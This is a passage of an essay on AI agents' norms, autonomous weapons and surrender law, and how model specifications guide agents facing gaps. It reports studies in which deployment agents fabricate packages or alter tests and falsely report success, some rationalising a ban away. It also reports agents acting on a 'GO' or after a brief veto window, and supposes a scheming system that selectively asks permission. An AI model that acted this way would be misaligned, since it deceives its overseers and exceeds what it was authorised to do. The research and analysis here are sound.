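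½ × (1 + tanh(b × m))

Here tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. Suppose 55 agents out of 100 favour one option, so m is 0.1. If b is 2, the next agent has a 60% chance of picking the popular option, which is more than the option's current share, so the lead tends to grow. At 60 to 40 the chance is 69%, and at 69 to 31 it is 82%. If b is 0.5, the chance at 55 to 45 is only 52.5%, and the lead tends to shrink. In this model, a small accidental majority can take over a large group only if b is above 1.

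Real models also had a limit on group size, beyond which agreement became extremely unlikely: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size in the study. These models are old, but the more capable ones could generally reach agreement in larger groups, so current models may well reach it in even larger ones.

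De Marzo told Öz that individually aligned agents can settle into a harmful state through conformity alone. The experiment makes this plausible but does not show it directly, because neither option was better than the other. An agent with reason to think the majority was wrong might resist it. The second of Anthropic's trust tests suggests that many models would not resist strongly enough, though the agents in that test discussed evidence instead of just seeing one another's choices.

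### Whether people owe these conventions anything

In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) point out that interacting agents can develop norms nobody programmed, and that harmful norms can spread among them by imitation. People who deal with such agents may wonder whether they have to respect those norms.

Hart distinguished a shared habit from a rule, which exists only if people treat a departure from it as grounds for criticism. By that test, De Marzo's thousand agents had only a habit. "HOLD" was closer to a rule, since agents complained when others ignored it. But even a real rule does not bind outsiders just because insiders follow it, in the same way that burglars' promises to one another do not bind their victims.

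The agents may have made promises they had no right to make. One agent on the board agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off. Another urged it to keep its promise, and the first agent apparently went ahead. Keeping one's word is a good norm, but the task belonged to OpenAI, which had not agreed to give it up. Silence is also a weak basis for consent. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and proceeded when none came. A person reading the board could hardly have understood the message in that time, let alone objected.

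A convention among agents can matter morally once people rely on it. Suppose restaurant-booking assistants begin, without anyone planning it, to release their surplus tables at noon. Restaurants start to plan their staffing around this, and people without assistants learn to phone at five past twelve. Changing the practice overnight would harm these restaurants and diners, so a developer should probably give them notice first. That duty is to them, not to the assistants. For the same reason, if the convention shut out everyone who books by phone, its use by all the assistants would not justify it.

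Changing the convention could be difficult, however. People who dislike it have no equivalent of a legislature to petition, because nobody wrote it and nobody has the power to repeal it. If one developer changes its assistant, that assistant may only get worse at getting tables while the others carry on as before, so the developers would probably have to agree on a change together.

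## Surrender to machines and other signals meant for people

Machines can miss the meaning of human conventions, just as an outsider could easily have missed what OpenAI's agents meant when they used "HOLD" and "VETO" among themselves. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands relies on the enemy to recognize the gesture and stop shooting. The enemy may now be a drone or an armed robot whose operator is watching through a camera or not watching at all.

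### What the law requires

Two treaties contain the main rules, as two American officers who teach law, William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, explain in Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023). Article 23(c) of the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has laid down his arms, or can no longer defend himself, and "has surrendered at discretion", meaning unconditionally. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. A person qualifies in any of these ways:

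- The enemy has the person in its power.
- The person clearly expresses an intention to surrender.
- Wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left the person incapable of self-defence.

Anyone who then commits a hostile act or tries to escape loses the protection. Article 41 also protects people whom the attacker "should" have recognised as hors de combat in the circumstances, so failing to notice raised hands is no excuse if a reasonable attacker would have noticed them.

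Soldiers who surrender have to make their intention clear, but no treaty lists the accepted gestures. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes common practice. On land, soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands. A tank crew can turn the main gun away and climb out. A white flag is less clear than most people think, because it traditionally signals a request for talks. The crew of an aircraft in flight has no universally accepted way to surrender.

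The American military manual also requires that accepting the surrender be feasible. For example, the crew of an anti-aircraft gun might fire at one plane, then raise their hands seconds before a second plane attacks. The second pilot can hardly land and take them prisoner. Jasutis and colleagues object that Article 41 contains no such condition, and that calling surrender an "offer" wrongly suggests that the enemy may decline it. But their own test also depends on whether the other side could reasonably have noticed the surrender and responded. Both positions excuse a pilot who could not have seen the gesture in time. They differ over an attacker who sees it but has no safe way to take prisoners, which is the normal situation for a drone.

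### Surrendering to an aircraft

During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents had got out of a truck and wanted to surrender. Headquarters passed on a military lawyer's advice that the men "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", and the crew killed them both.

The lawyer took the strict view that surrender to an aircraft never counts because the crew cannot take anyone into custody. The scholar Adam Roberts called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". The more widely held view is that whether such a surrender counts depends on the circumstances. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on an island near Kuwait City signalled their surrender to a low-flying American drone that was checking the damage from a battleship's guns. Ground troops later landed and took them prisoner.

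Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte prefer the flexible view and apply it to drones. They compare a drone operator to a lone infantry soldier sent to meet a group of Russians and lead them back. The operator can see that the Russians have their hands up, acknowledge them by moving the drone, and show them where to walk. The drone doesn't need a weapon, since soldiers can also surrender to an unarmed medic. In their view, a soldier has surrendered once he comes to the agreed place, raises his hands and follows the drone.

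On the strict view, the soldier is technically still a lawful target throughout his walk to the Ukrainian troops. On the flexible view, he is already a prisoner of war, so Ukraine owes him food, shelter and medical care, which a small quadcopter cannot deliver. Someone also has to tell other Ukrainian units not to shoot him. The comparison with an infantry soldier works because a person is flying the drone, so it applies much less well to surrendering to a machine that nobody is controlling.

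### Surrenders in Ukraine

Ukraine set up a project called "I Want to Live" in 2022 for Russian soldiers who wish to surrender. Its drone procedure has five steps:

1. The soldier contacts the project by telephone or chatbot. Staff record his details and send him instructions and a location.
2. He goes there and waits for a quadcopter.
3. When it arrives, he keeps it in sight and raises both hands.
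4. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him.
5. He follows the drone to Ukrainian soldiers. If he loses sight of it, he waits for another.

The procedure removes much of the ambiguity because both sides know beforehand what each movement means. By early 2023, Ukraine's defence ministry had counted 1.2 million inquiries to the project. That figure is weak evidence of how many soldiers surrendered, and the ministry's video from November 2022 confirmed only that at least one had surrendered by drone.

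Soldiers who surrender in the middle of a fight have no such arrangement. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that its machines had captured a position in the Kharkiv region that infantry had failed to take. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* relays the brigade's account and video. In that account, a flying drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up the entrance to a dugout. As a second robot approached, two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign that read "We want to surrender", and a small reconnaissance drone led them to Ukrainian lines. Human operators steered all the machines. The brigade claims this was the first such capture but did not give the date of the fight.

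In January 2026, the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid released a video in which three Russian soldiers approach an armed ground robot one by one, take off their gear and lie down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous but also says it works "under remote supervision". Its software can find, lock onto and track targets, but that does not mean it can recognise a surrender. Most likely, a person was watching and giving the orders. The video comes from the company that sells the robot and has not been independently confirmed.

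President Volodymyr Zelenskyy later said that, for the first time in the war, unmanned systems alone had taken a position whose defenders surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* could not establish which operation he meant. The closest match it found was an assault north of Kharkiv, but the brigade responsible reported finding Russian corpses afterward and did not mention prisoners.

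None of these cases shows a machine deciding by itself to accept a surrender. Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko reported in *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (Articles of War, February 2025) that human operators on both sides generally still chose the target before AI guided the drone to it, although Ukraine had claimed in 2023 to be using some drones without human oversight. Even with a human operator, there may be a few seconds when the target can raise his hands but nobody can call off the drone.

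### Unclear cases

A badly wounded man doesn't have to raise his arms to be protected, because Article 41 covers people whose wounds leave them incapable of defending themselves. But a wound alone is not enough, since an injured soldier can keep shooting. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that what attackers should recognise depends on what they can perceive. An infantryman in a trench can hear a man screaming when a pilot overhead cannot, and the law judges each on the information reasonably available to him.

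Wood argues that a system's limits restrict where commanders may use it, so they do not excuse a failure to recognise people who are out of the fight. Otherwise, applying this standard to machines could seem to reward poor sensors, since less would be expected of a robot that sees less. He adds that any autonomous weapon arguably needs some way to recognise such people, unless commanders use it where this is unnecessary, such as for a single strike that cannot hit someone already wounded.

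A soldier may also surrender while his comrades keep firing. Jasutis and colleagues imagine several soldiers 50 metres away who leave their trench, lay down their weapons and raise their hands while others keep shooting. Their opponents may continue to fight, but only against those who have not surrendered. The soldiers who have surrendered may still die in the crossfire, as wounded soldiers sometimes do. A machine would therefore have to judge each person separately, and a robot that decided whether the trench as a whole was hostile would get this case wrong. A robot loaded with mines would also fail, because mines cannot hit one man in a trench without hitting the man next to him.

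Sometimes nobody can take the soldier into custody, for example when a drone finds him far from any Ukrainian troops. Jasutis and colleagues discuss a similar case involving only people, in which four guards are watching 60 prisoners when a battle begins and their commander calls them back. The guards must leave the prisoners unharmed, even though some may rejoin the enemy. The same reasoning suggests that the drone should leave the soldier alone.

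Sparrow (2015) points out in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that a soldier who surrenders to a machine that cannot hold him, and whom nobody comes to collect, would be within his rights to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. He would then give up very little by surrendering to a drone, and the other side might come to treat every surrender as a trick.

Some soldiers may qualify for protection even if they are unhurt and do not want to surrender. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) describes a platoon, armed only with rifles, that meets tanks in the desert. Umbrello and Wood argue that if the platoon can neither damage the tanks nor call for help, it is already out of the fight. If foot soldiers accompany the tanks, the platoon is back in the fight because it has someone to shoot at. This reasoning might require a heavily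 armoured robot to spare many soldiers. But armies regularly bomb troops who cannot hit back, and Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer to that objection. By 2025, Wood had moved to the narrower view that nobody who is conscious, able to fight and uncaptured is truly defenceless.

### Sparrow's argument and Wood's reply

Sparrow argues that a machine could be good at telling soldiers from civilians and still be bad at recognising surrender. It has to see what people are doing as well as what they are, perhaps through smoke or in poor light. Surrender gestures also vary between countries and types of unit, so in Sparrow's view the machine has to identify intentions. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and submit, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so clear that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. The machine must also judge whether these intentions are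 genuine.

There are at least three possible standards for how well a machine must recognize surrender. It could have to match real soldiers, who are sometimes careless, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or be nearly perfect. Someone who mainly wants fewer deaths should accept the lowest standard, because any machine that does better than real soldiers will save lives, but someone who thinks each surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should ask for a higher one.

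Sparrow does not rule out all use of such weapons. A torpedo cannot recognise surrender either, but the person who fires it can check the target first, and it arrives within minutes. He calls this a tight leash. An unmanned submarine that hunts ships across a wide area for months is on a long leash, and nobody checks whether a ship has surrendered before the submarine attacks it. Sparrow suspects that anyone who deploys one fails to take reasonable precautions for the people on those ships and comes close to breaking the rule against ordering that there be no survivors, but he says he is still undecided.

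Wood replies that the law does not require anyone to read minds. A surrendering soldier must express the intention clearly, and putting down a weapon and raising both hands is a visible pattern that software can learn. He cites reports that South Korean sentry guns can recognise several signs of surrender. He also argues that the law regulates attacks rather than weapons as such, so a system that cannot recognise surrender might be lawful for shooting down missiles but unlawful in a trench.

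This answers much of Sparrow's worry about intentions, though reports of what a sentry gun can do are weak evidence of how it would perform in battle. Sparrow also raised his doubts about computer vision more than a decade ago, and the technology has improved greatly since. His concern about feigned surrender is harder to dismiss, because a false gesture can look exactly like a real one. The two take fairly similar positions on policy. Sparrow thinks the most promising remedy he considers is to confine such weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise or rare, such as attacks on submerged submarines.

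Requiring a person to approve each attack would be simpler, but it fails when the enemy jams communications or events move too fast for the person to respond. Requiring approval only when the machine is uncertain would not be enough, because the machine may be confident and wrong.

### Signs that machines can read

Another approach is to change the signal. Sparrow considers electronic beacons that would broadcast an agreed surrender message. Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry them, but it is hard to imagine every soldier doing so, let alone every insurgent. The beacons would also solve the problem only if they became the sole valid way to surrender to a machine, because otherwise the machine would still have to understand raised hands. Under that rule, a soldier with a broken beacon would have no way to surrender to a machine.

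Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose a modern counterpart to the red cross. Hospitals would broadcast a protective signal by radar or radio. For individuals, they suggest putting an electronic tag on the weapon instead of the person, so that a machine would spare anyone without a tag. Drones could also learn to recognise surrendering and wounded people from their posture, though they would have to distinguish these people from soldiers lying in ambush.

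Tagging weapons avoids the problem of the broken beacon, because a failed tag would protect its carrier. But every weapons manufacturer would have to take part, and armies would have to tag all existing weapons. They would also have a strong reason to refuse, since enemy machines could use the tags to aim.

Hinck and colleagues worry about misuse too. People can photograph a red cross painted on an ammunition store and complain about it, but a false radio signal is invisible, and a drone that spares a target because of one may never report it. They suggest digital certificates, which a neutral body such as the International Committee of the Red Cross could issue and revoke. A standard certificate takes up one or two kilobytes, while a simple radio tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate. Jamming could still block a genuine signal. These signals look more practical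 for hospitals than for individual soldiers trying to surrender.

### How many flagged people are really surrendering

Suppose a machine detects 1,000 enemy soldiers, 20 of whom are surrendering. Its recogniser flags 95% of those surrendering and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged as surrendering | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surrendering** | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| **Still fighting** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
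| **Total** | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flagged soldiers, or 28%, are really surrendering. The recogniser is fairly accurate, but there are so many more soldiers still fighting that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the genuine cases. If 200 of the 1,000 were surrendering, the recogniser would flag 190 of them and 40 others, and 83% of the flags would be right. This supports the complaint in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that critics treat reliability as a simple measure when it depends heavily on context.

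A machine that acted on the more likely possibility would treat all 68 as fighters, since each has a 72% chance of being one. It would then attack all 20 soldiers who were surrendering, just as it would without a recogniser.

A better rule takes account of how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a soldier is surrendering, L the cost of attacking someone who has surrendered, and F the cost of sparing someone who is still fighting. The average cost of each choice is then:

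Attack: p × L

Hold fire: (1 − p) × F

Holding fire is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

p > F / (F + L)

If killing a surrendered soldier is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, the machine should hold fire when the chance that a soldier is surrendering is above 10%. That chance is 28% for each of the 68 flagged soldiers, so it should hold fire on all of them. It would still attack the one surrendering soldier it failed to flag, and other machines with the same software would probably make the same mistake.

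Unlike the cost rule, Article 41 does not weigh a surrendered soldier's life against military advantage. If holding a bridge mattered so much that F was 20 times L, the threshold would be about 95%, and the cost rule would allow an attack on a soldier who was 90% likely to be surrendering. Article 41 would forbid the attack if he had clearly expressed his surrender and the attacker should have recognised it.

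The law can also be more permissive than the cost rule. If a soldier is crouching oddly and there is a 28% chance that he is surrendering, a machine following the cost rule would spare him. But Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte explain that an army need not presume surrender without a clear sign, and an odd crouch is not one. When there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, however, an attacker must presume that they are.

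Finally, p depends on the machine's camera and software, but the legal test is what the attacker should have recognised. A man standing in the open with his hands up has clearly expressed his surrender, even if the machine scores him at 5% because its lens is dirty. A commander who knew that the lenses often got dirty would struggle to argue that nobody could have recognised the surrender.

### Feigned surrender

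If a machine always holds fire when it detects raised hands, every soldier has a reason to raise them. Sparrow expects soldiers to raise their hands when a machine appears and start fighting again once it has gone. This would be another case of people adapting strategically to a deployed system.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means gaining the enemy's confidence in a legal protection in order to betray it. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is a standard example. It is less clear how the article applies to a soldier who pretends to surrender to a drone, waits for it to leave and shoots at somebody else an hour later. One could argue that he betrayed the confidence of the people who deployed the drone, but they may never have known he was there.

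False surrenders can quickly make human soldiers less willing to accept real ones. Jasutis and colleagues describe at least two ambushes in Iraq in 2003 in which Iraqis pretended to surrender and then killed American marines. American soldiers became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not surrender in exactly the right way. Sri Lanka's army chief said that few of his soldiers were willing to take prisoners in the country's civil war because Tamil Tiger rebels hid suicide bombers among surrendering fighters.

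The same thing can happen in the numerical example. Suppose 180 of the 980 fighters learn to raise their hands whenever the machine appears. The recogniser flags 95% of them, or 171, as well as the 19 genuine cases and 5% of the other 800 fighters, or 40. Only 19 of the 230 flagged fighters, about 8%, are now surrendering. This is below the 10% threshold, so a machine that applied it would start shooting at people with their hands up. Fighters would soon learn that surrender no longer worked, and those who had wanted to give up would have to keep fighting or run.

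Asking for something that a pretender would not want to do would help more than a better camera, which would not help much because the 171 really do have their hands up. Wood notes that recognised ways of surrendering usually involve giving up the means to fight. The Ukrainian procedure goes further, since a soldier who follows a drone to enemy lines ends up a prisoner whether or not he meant to surrender. But this requires troops nearby to receive him.

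F is smaller when a robot rather than a soldier approaches a false surrender, because the robot's owner risks money instead of a soldier's life. If L is 99 times F, the threshold falls to 1%, and the machine should still hold fire when only 8% of the gestures are genuine. F falls only so far, however, because it also includes the deaths of anyone the spared fighter later kills.

Bendett and Kirichenko worry that if Ukraine trains its drones to follow the law, Russian soldiers might dress as civilians to avoid attack. The more consistently a machine respects a protected sign, the more useful the sign becomes to people who have no right to use it. But if machines stopped respecting the sign, that would mainly harm the people it is meant to protect.

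### Patrol cars on a Californian freeway

Drivers also rely on signals meant for a human observer. Highway patrol officers sometimes hold back traffic by driving slowly in front of it, and drivers understand that they should stay behind. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

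One plausible explanation is that software can easily mistake a slow patrol car for an ordinary slow vehicle, which it may overtake. The patrol car is a signal because an officer is deliberately using it to block the road. Fortune also reported Waymo's finding that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Both reports can be true, because such a rare signal hardly affects an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

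The problem is easier for cars than for weapons. Staying behind a slow vehicle by mistake usually causes a delay of only a few minutes, so the threshold for obeying can be very low, and few people have much to gain by impersonating the highway patrol. California's response resembled the remedy Sparrow favours for weapons. The cars could still drive on city streets, but not on the roads where they had misread the signals.

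### The talks in Geneva

No regulator can withdraw autonomous weapons from use the way a state regulator can take vehicles off the road. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a United Nations convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, urged governments to agree on new international law by 2026.

Lundgren and Wood report in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (draft of November 3, 2026) that the expert group in these talks has agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, without intervention by a human operator. The group also has a working text, but neither the definition nor the text is a treaty.

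Lundgren and Wood think the definition is too broad, because it could include a system designed to shoot down missiles if the debris might kill someone. But it excludes robots whose operators choose the targets by remote control, so it probably excludes the robots in the Ukrainian cases. Article 41 would still govern surrender to such robots even if a treaty banned everything within the definition.

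## What an agent should do when its instructions run out

Even a finished treaty on autonomous weapons would leave some cases open, because no drafter can imagine every battlefield. People who instruct AI agents can't foresee every situation either. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's objective to a contract, and lawyers and economists have studied for decades how contracts work despite their gaps.

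### The vase in the way

Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the contract includes neither exception. A complete contract would settle what each side owes in every possible circumstance. Nobody can think of them all, and working out terms for the ones people can think of takes time and money. Some terms would be pointless because no court could check the facts they depend on. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later, and then renegotiate or let a judge decide.

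The designer of an AI system has a similar problem with the reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions routinely leave something out, and that this is largely unavoidable even with careful engineering. In their main example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase stands in its path. The reward counts only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract pays per box and does not mention vases would walk around it. Law and custom add unwritten terms to the worker's contract, but not to the robot's reward, so a worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. The worker and employer both know this when they sign, which makes it reasonable to sign a contract full of gaps.

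An instruction to disturb the surroundings as little as possible would save this vase, but it would be wrong if the boxes held equipment for badly injured patients. It might be right again if the vase were sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict, as the worker does, which actions the people around them would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions, rather than have designers build in one community's values.

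Language models have since made some progress towards this. They have learned from a vast amount of writing about how people treat one another's property, and a robot running on one would very probably steer round the vase. But the worker also has a wage and a reputation to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such outside penalties are hard to apply to AI. Employers have to pay workers to make an effort because workers have interests of their own. An AI system in principle has only the goal its designers gave it, but in practice a system that has learned an imperfect version of that goal can also end up at odds with them.

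The analogy is weakest in second-order situations. The worker can draw on long-established custom about breaking vases. No custom exists for ending a deadlock between two shopping agents with mirror-image orders, so even an agent that understood human norms perfectly would not find one. Courts can supply a missing term, but slowly. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a bereavement discount in November 2022. A tribunal held the airline to the offer 15 months later, in February 2024.

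### Claude's constitution

Some developers write long documents to guide their models in cases that nobody has listed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, for two reasons. It describes Claude as capable enough to work like an experienced professional, who does not need a rigid checklist. It also warns that training on a rule might teach Claude something unintended. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this would not help, Claude might learn that it cares more about avoiding blame than about the person. That lesson could then affect its behaviour in different situations.

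Askell and colleagues still favour rules where mistakes would do serious harm, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation, so the constitution includes a few things that Claude must never do.

It also covers agents that aren't Claude's principals. When Claude bargains with another person's agent, it should represent only its own principal, while being honest and considerate to the other person. It should be courteous to the other agent if that agent is courteous in return, and may treat it with suspicion if it becomes hostile. Claude does not have to obey the other agent, because instructions from anyone but a principal count only as information. By this standard, the "GO" on the OpenAI agents' message board gave nobody permission to attack. When one copy of Claude directs others, it is their principal, but what they send back to it counts only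 as information.

This covers how Ana's agent should treat Ben's, but not how to end the deadlock. It also doesn't cover whether the agents that were rewriting the same program could risk their users' requests on a tournament. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that roles can be ambiguous when agents work with a lot of autonomy inside larger systems. For now they ask Claude to use discernment, and add that they "will likely provide more detailed guidance about these settings in the future". *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, also mentions supplementary guidelines that give narrower advice on matters such as tool integrations.

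### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) relies more on explicit rules in its Model Spec. Each instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level wins in a conflict:

1. **Root:** rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** other instructions from OpenAI.
3. **Developer:** instructions from companies and programmers who build products on the model.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using the product.
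5. **Guideline:** defaults that the model can drop if the context suggests it.

When two instructions have the same level of authority, the later one replaces the earlier one. Text from tools and web pages has no authority unless someone higher up grants it. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

An agent that acts on its own must first have an agreed scope, which covers what it may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. Every scope needs such a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. The agent may not go beyond the scope even to do the user a favour, and any agents it delegates to must keep to the same limits. If the user's aims are unclear, it should do whatever risks the least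 irreversible harm. For example, when a user wants a tidier inbox, it should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them.

None of these rules is about bargaining, but they would have helped Ana. OpenAI counts even generating text as a possible cost to the user, and a time limit could have ended the exchange well before the 900th message. Limits on time and spending help in unforeseen situations because they work even if the agent doesn't notice anything unusual.

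The chain of command helps less in the case of the three users who each wanted the same program in a different language. It ranks the instructions given to a single agent, but here each agent had only one clear instruction, which conflicted with those given to the other agents.

These provisions come from the October 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI revised it in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the chain of command or to the guidance on side effects. The main changes concern matters such as how models should treat teenagers.

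### Rules or judgment

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts that more capable models need fewer detailed instructions. Its best argument for explicit rules is that many questions about conduct have no answer that everyone accepts, and intelligence alone is not enough to settle the trade-offs. If a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all these choices itself. A published rule lets people see a choice, argue about it and change it. It also helps users tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or intended. OpenAI expects ambiguity to become a more serious problem as models do more on their own.

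The best argument for letting an agent use judgment is that no list of rules is ever complete. An agent that asks what a rule is for, as Fuller did, could see that holding forty restaurant tables abuses free cancellation, even though the rules permit each booking.

The two companies are closer in practice than these arguments suggest. OpenAI doubts that explicit rules will capture everything important and expects trust to depend increasingly on skills such as avoiding bad surprises, while Anthropic keeps some fixed prohibitions. Both admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

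Comparing Claude to an experienced professional overlooks a difference in scale. When thousands of doctors use their own judgment, some reach different answers, and others can compare the results. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so its judgment can work like a rule for millions of people, even though nobody has written it down or approved it. Anyone who talks one copy into something harmful can also try the same argument on the rest. A bad rule can spread just as widely, but people can read it and object before a model follows it.

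A judgment that is reasonable for one agent can also be wrong when many agents make it. One diner who reserves a second table in case more friends come does little harm, but 20,000 assistants doing so in the same city on the same Friday would do a great deal. An agent could guard against this by asking what would happen if every copy in its position did the same, though it often won't know how many such copies there are.

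### Stopping, reversing and asking

Both companies want an uncertain agent to ask a person, and OpenAI adds that it should favour steps it can reverse. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, D the damage from a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. The agent should ask if:

p × D > c

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong hotel, and the room costs €200 and is nonrefundable. The average loss from guessing is €20, so it is worth asking the user a question that takes €2 worth of their attention. If the agent could correct the booking for €10, the average loss would be €1, and it should book without asking. But if the user is asleep and the price will rise by €50 overnight, the agent should book even the nonrefundable room.

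However, the agent may estimate p badly, and if it is confident but wrong in an unfamiliar situation, it won't ask. An agent that asks too little might circulate a lawyer's draft outside the in-house team, as in an example from Gabriel and colleagues. But OpenAI warns that users who must confirm every trivial step may start confirming everything automatically. Frequent asking doesn't prove good intentions either, because a scheming system could ask only about choices where it has little to lose and make the others alone, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out.

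Stopping can also cause harm, and Askell and colleagues reject the idea that being unhelpful is automatically safe. A robot that halts in front of the vase may delay equipment that patients urgently need. In the Flash Crash, many firms' trading programs paused at about the same time and left some shares with almost no buyers. An agent that stops halfway through replacing a program may leave a company with no working version. The rule that a model should do nothing when root rules conflict therefore suits a chatbot, which can decline to answer, better than an agent in the middle of a job. OpenAI's partial remedy is to prepare for an interruption before any irreversible step by making a backup, doing a trial run and recording how to undo the work.

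Caution can also fail when two agents are both cautious. If two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor and each waits for the other to pass, neither moves. Ana's and Ben's agents are in much the same position, since waiting looks safe and reversible to each. Asking their owners may not help if Ana and Ben each want to hear the other's offer first.

### Software agents with impossible tasks

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agents stop when they should. Matter studied agents that prepare a computer to run someone else's software by installing the packages it needs and running its tests. Matter wrote small programs that needed a package the agents could not get, for example because it was on a company's private server. The correct response was to report that the package was unavailable. The tests could pass only if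 the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests, and Matter counted either as fabrication.

The first runs used two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, with four models between them. The agents fabricated almost every time, and both systems reported success. Matter then gave SetupX, running on Qwen3.5 Plus, a rule that banned home-made replacements and called for a report instead. Fabrication fell from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24. Some agents discussed the rule and then broke it. One decided that its fake package did not count as a replacement because "it's providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

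To compare remedies, Matter built a simpler agent. One remedy was a complaint box, a tool for reporting that something was wrong with the task. Another was a written policy against cheating on tests. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication:

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| Complaint box | 16 | 16 |
| General policy | 16 | 16 |
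| General policy and complaint box | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also bans replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy with that ban, and complaint box | 2 | 0 |
| Ban in the agent's main instructions | 3 | 0 |
| Ban in the main instructions, and a complaint box that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The complaint box made no difference on its own, and neither model ever used it. Naming the forbidden act helped much more, which supports the case for explicit rules. But Qwen also needed a way to stop. With only the ban in its main instructions, it fabricated in 3 runs and kept trying in the other 13 until it reached the 60-step limit. When it could also end the run by filing a complaint, it reported the failure in 15 of 16 runs. The remedies did not make the agents give up too easily, since both models always succeeded with a similar program whose packages were available.

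The last remedy in the table also worked in SetupX once reporting was a tool like any other. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still fabricated. None did after Matter replaced the system's instructions, which stressed passing the tests, and removed a reminder that repeated this after every step. Matter made both changes at once, so either could have made the difference. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar effect among people: teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out, so it can be better to pay them a fixed salary.

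The comparison covers only two models and two impossible tasks. A missing package is also an ordinary problem that Matter could name in advance, which isn't possible with acts nobody has thought of. The most relevant evidence for unforeseen situations therefore comes from the general policy with the complaint box, which did not mention replacement packages. It helped Luna a great deal but did not help Qwen. Matter cites a larger experiment by Gomez in which the same combination cut cheating from 23.6% to 5.3% across eight models, so Qwen may be unusually resistant. Being able to ask for help can matter too. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the larger tasks. Telling it to stop and report the contradiction lowered this only to 54%, but giving it the option of asking a person lowered it to 9%.

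### Agents that asked the wrong person

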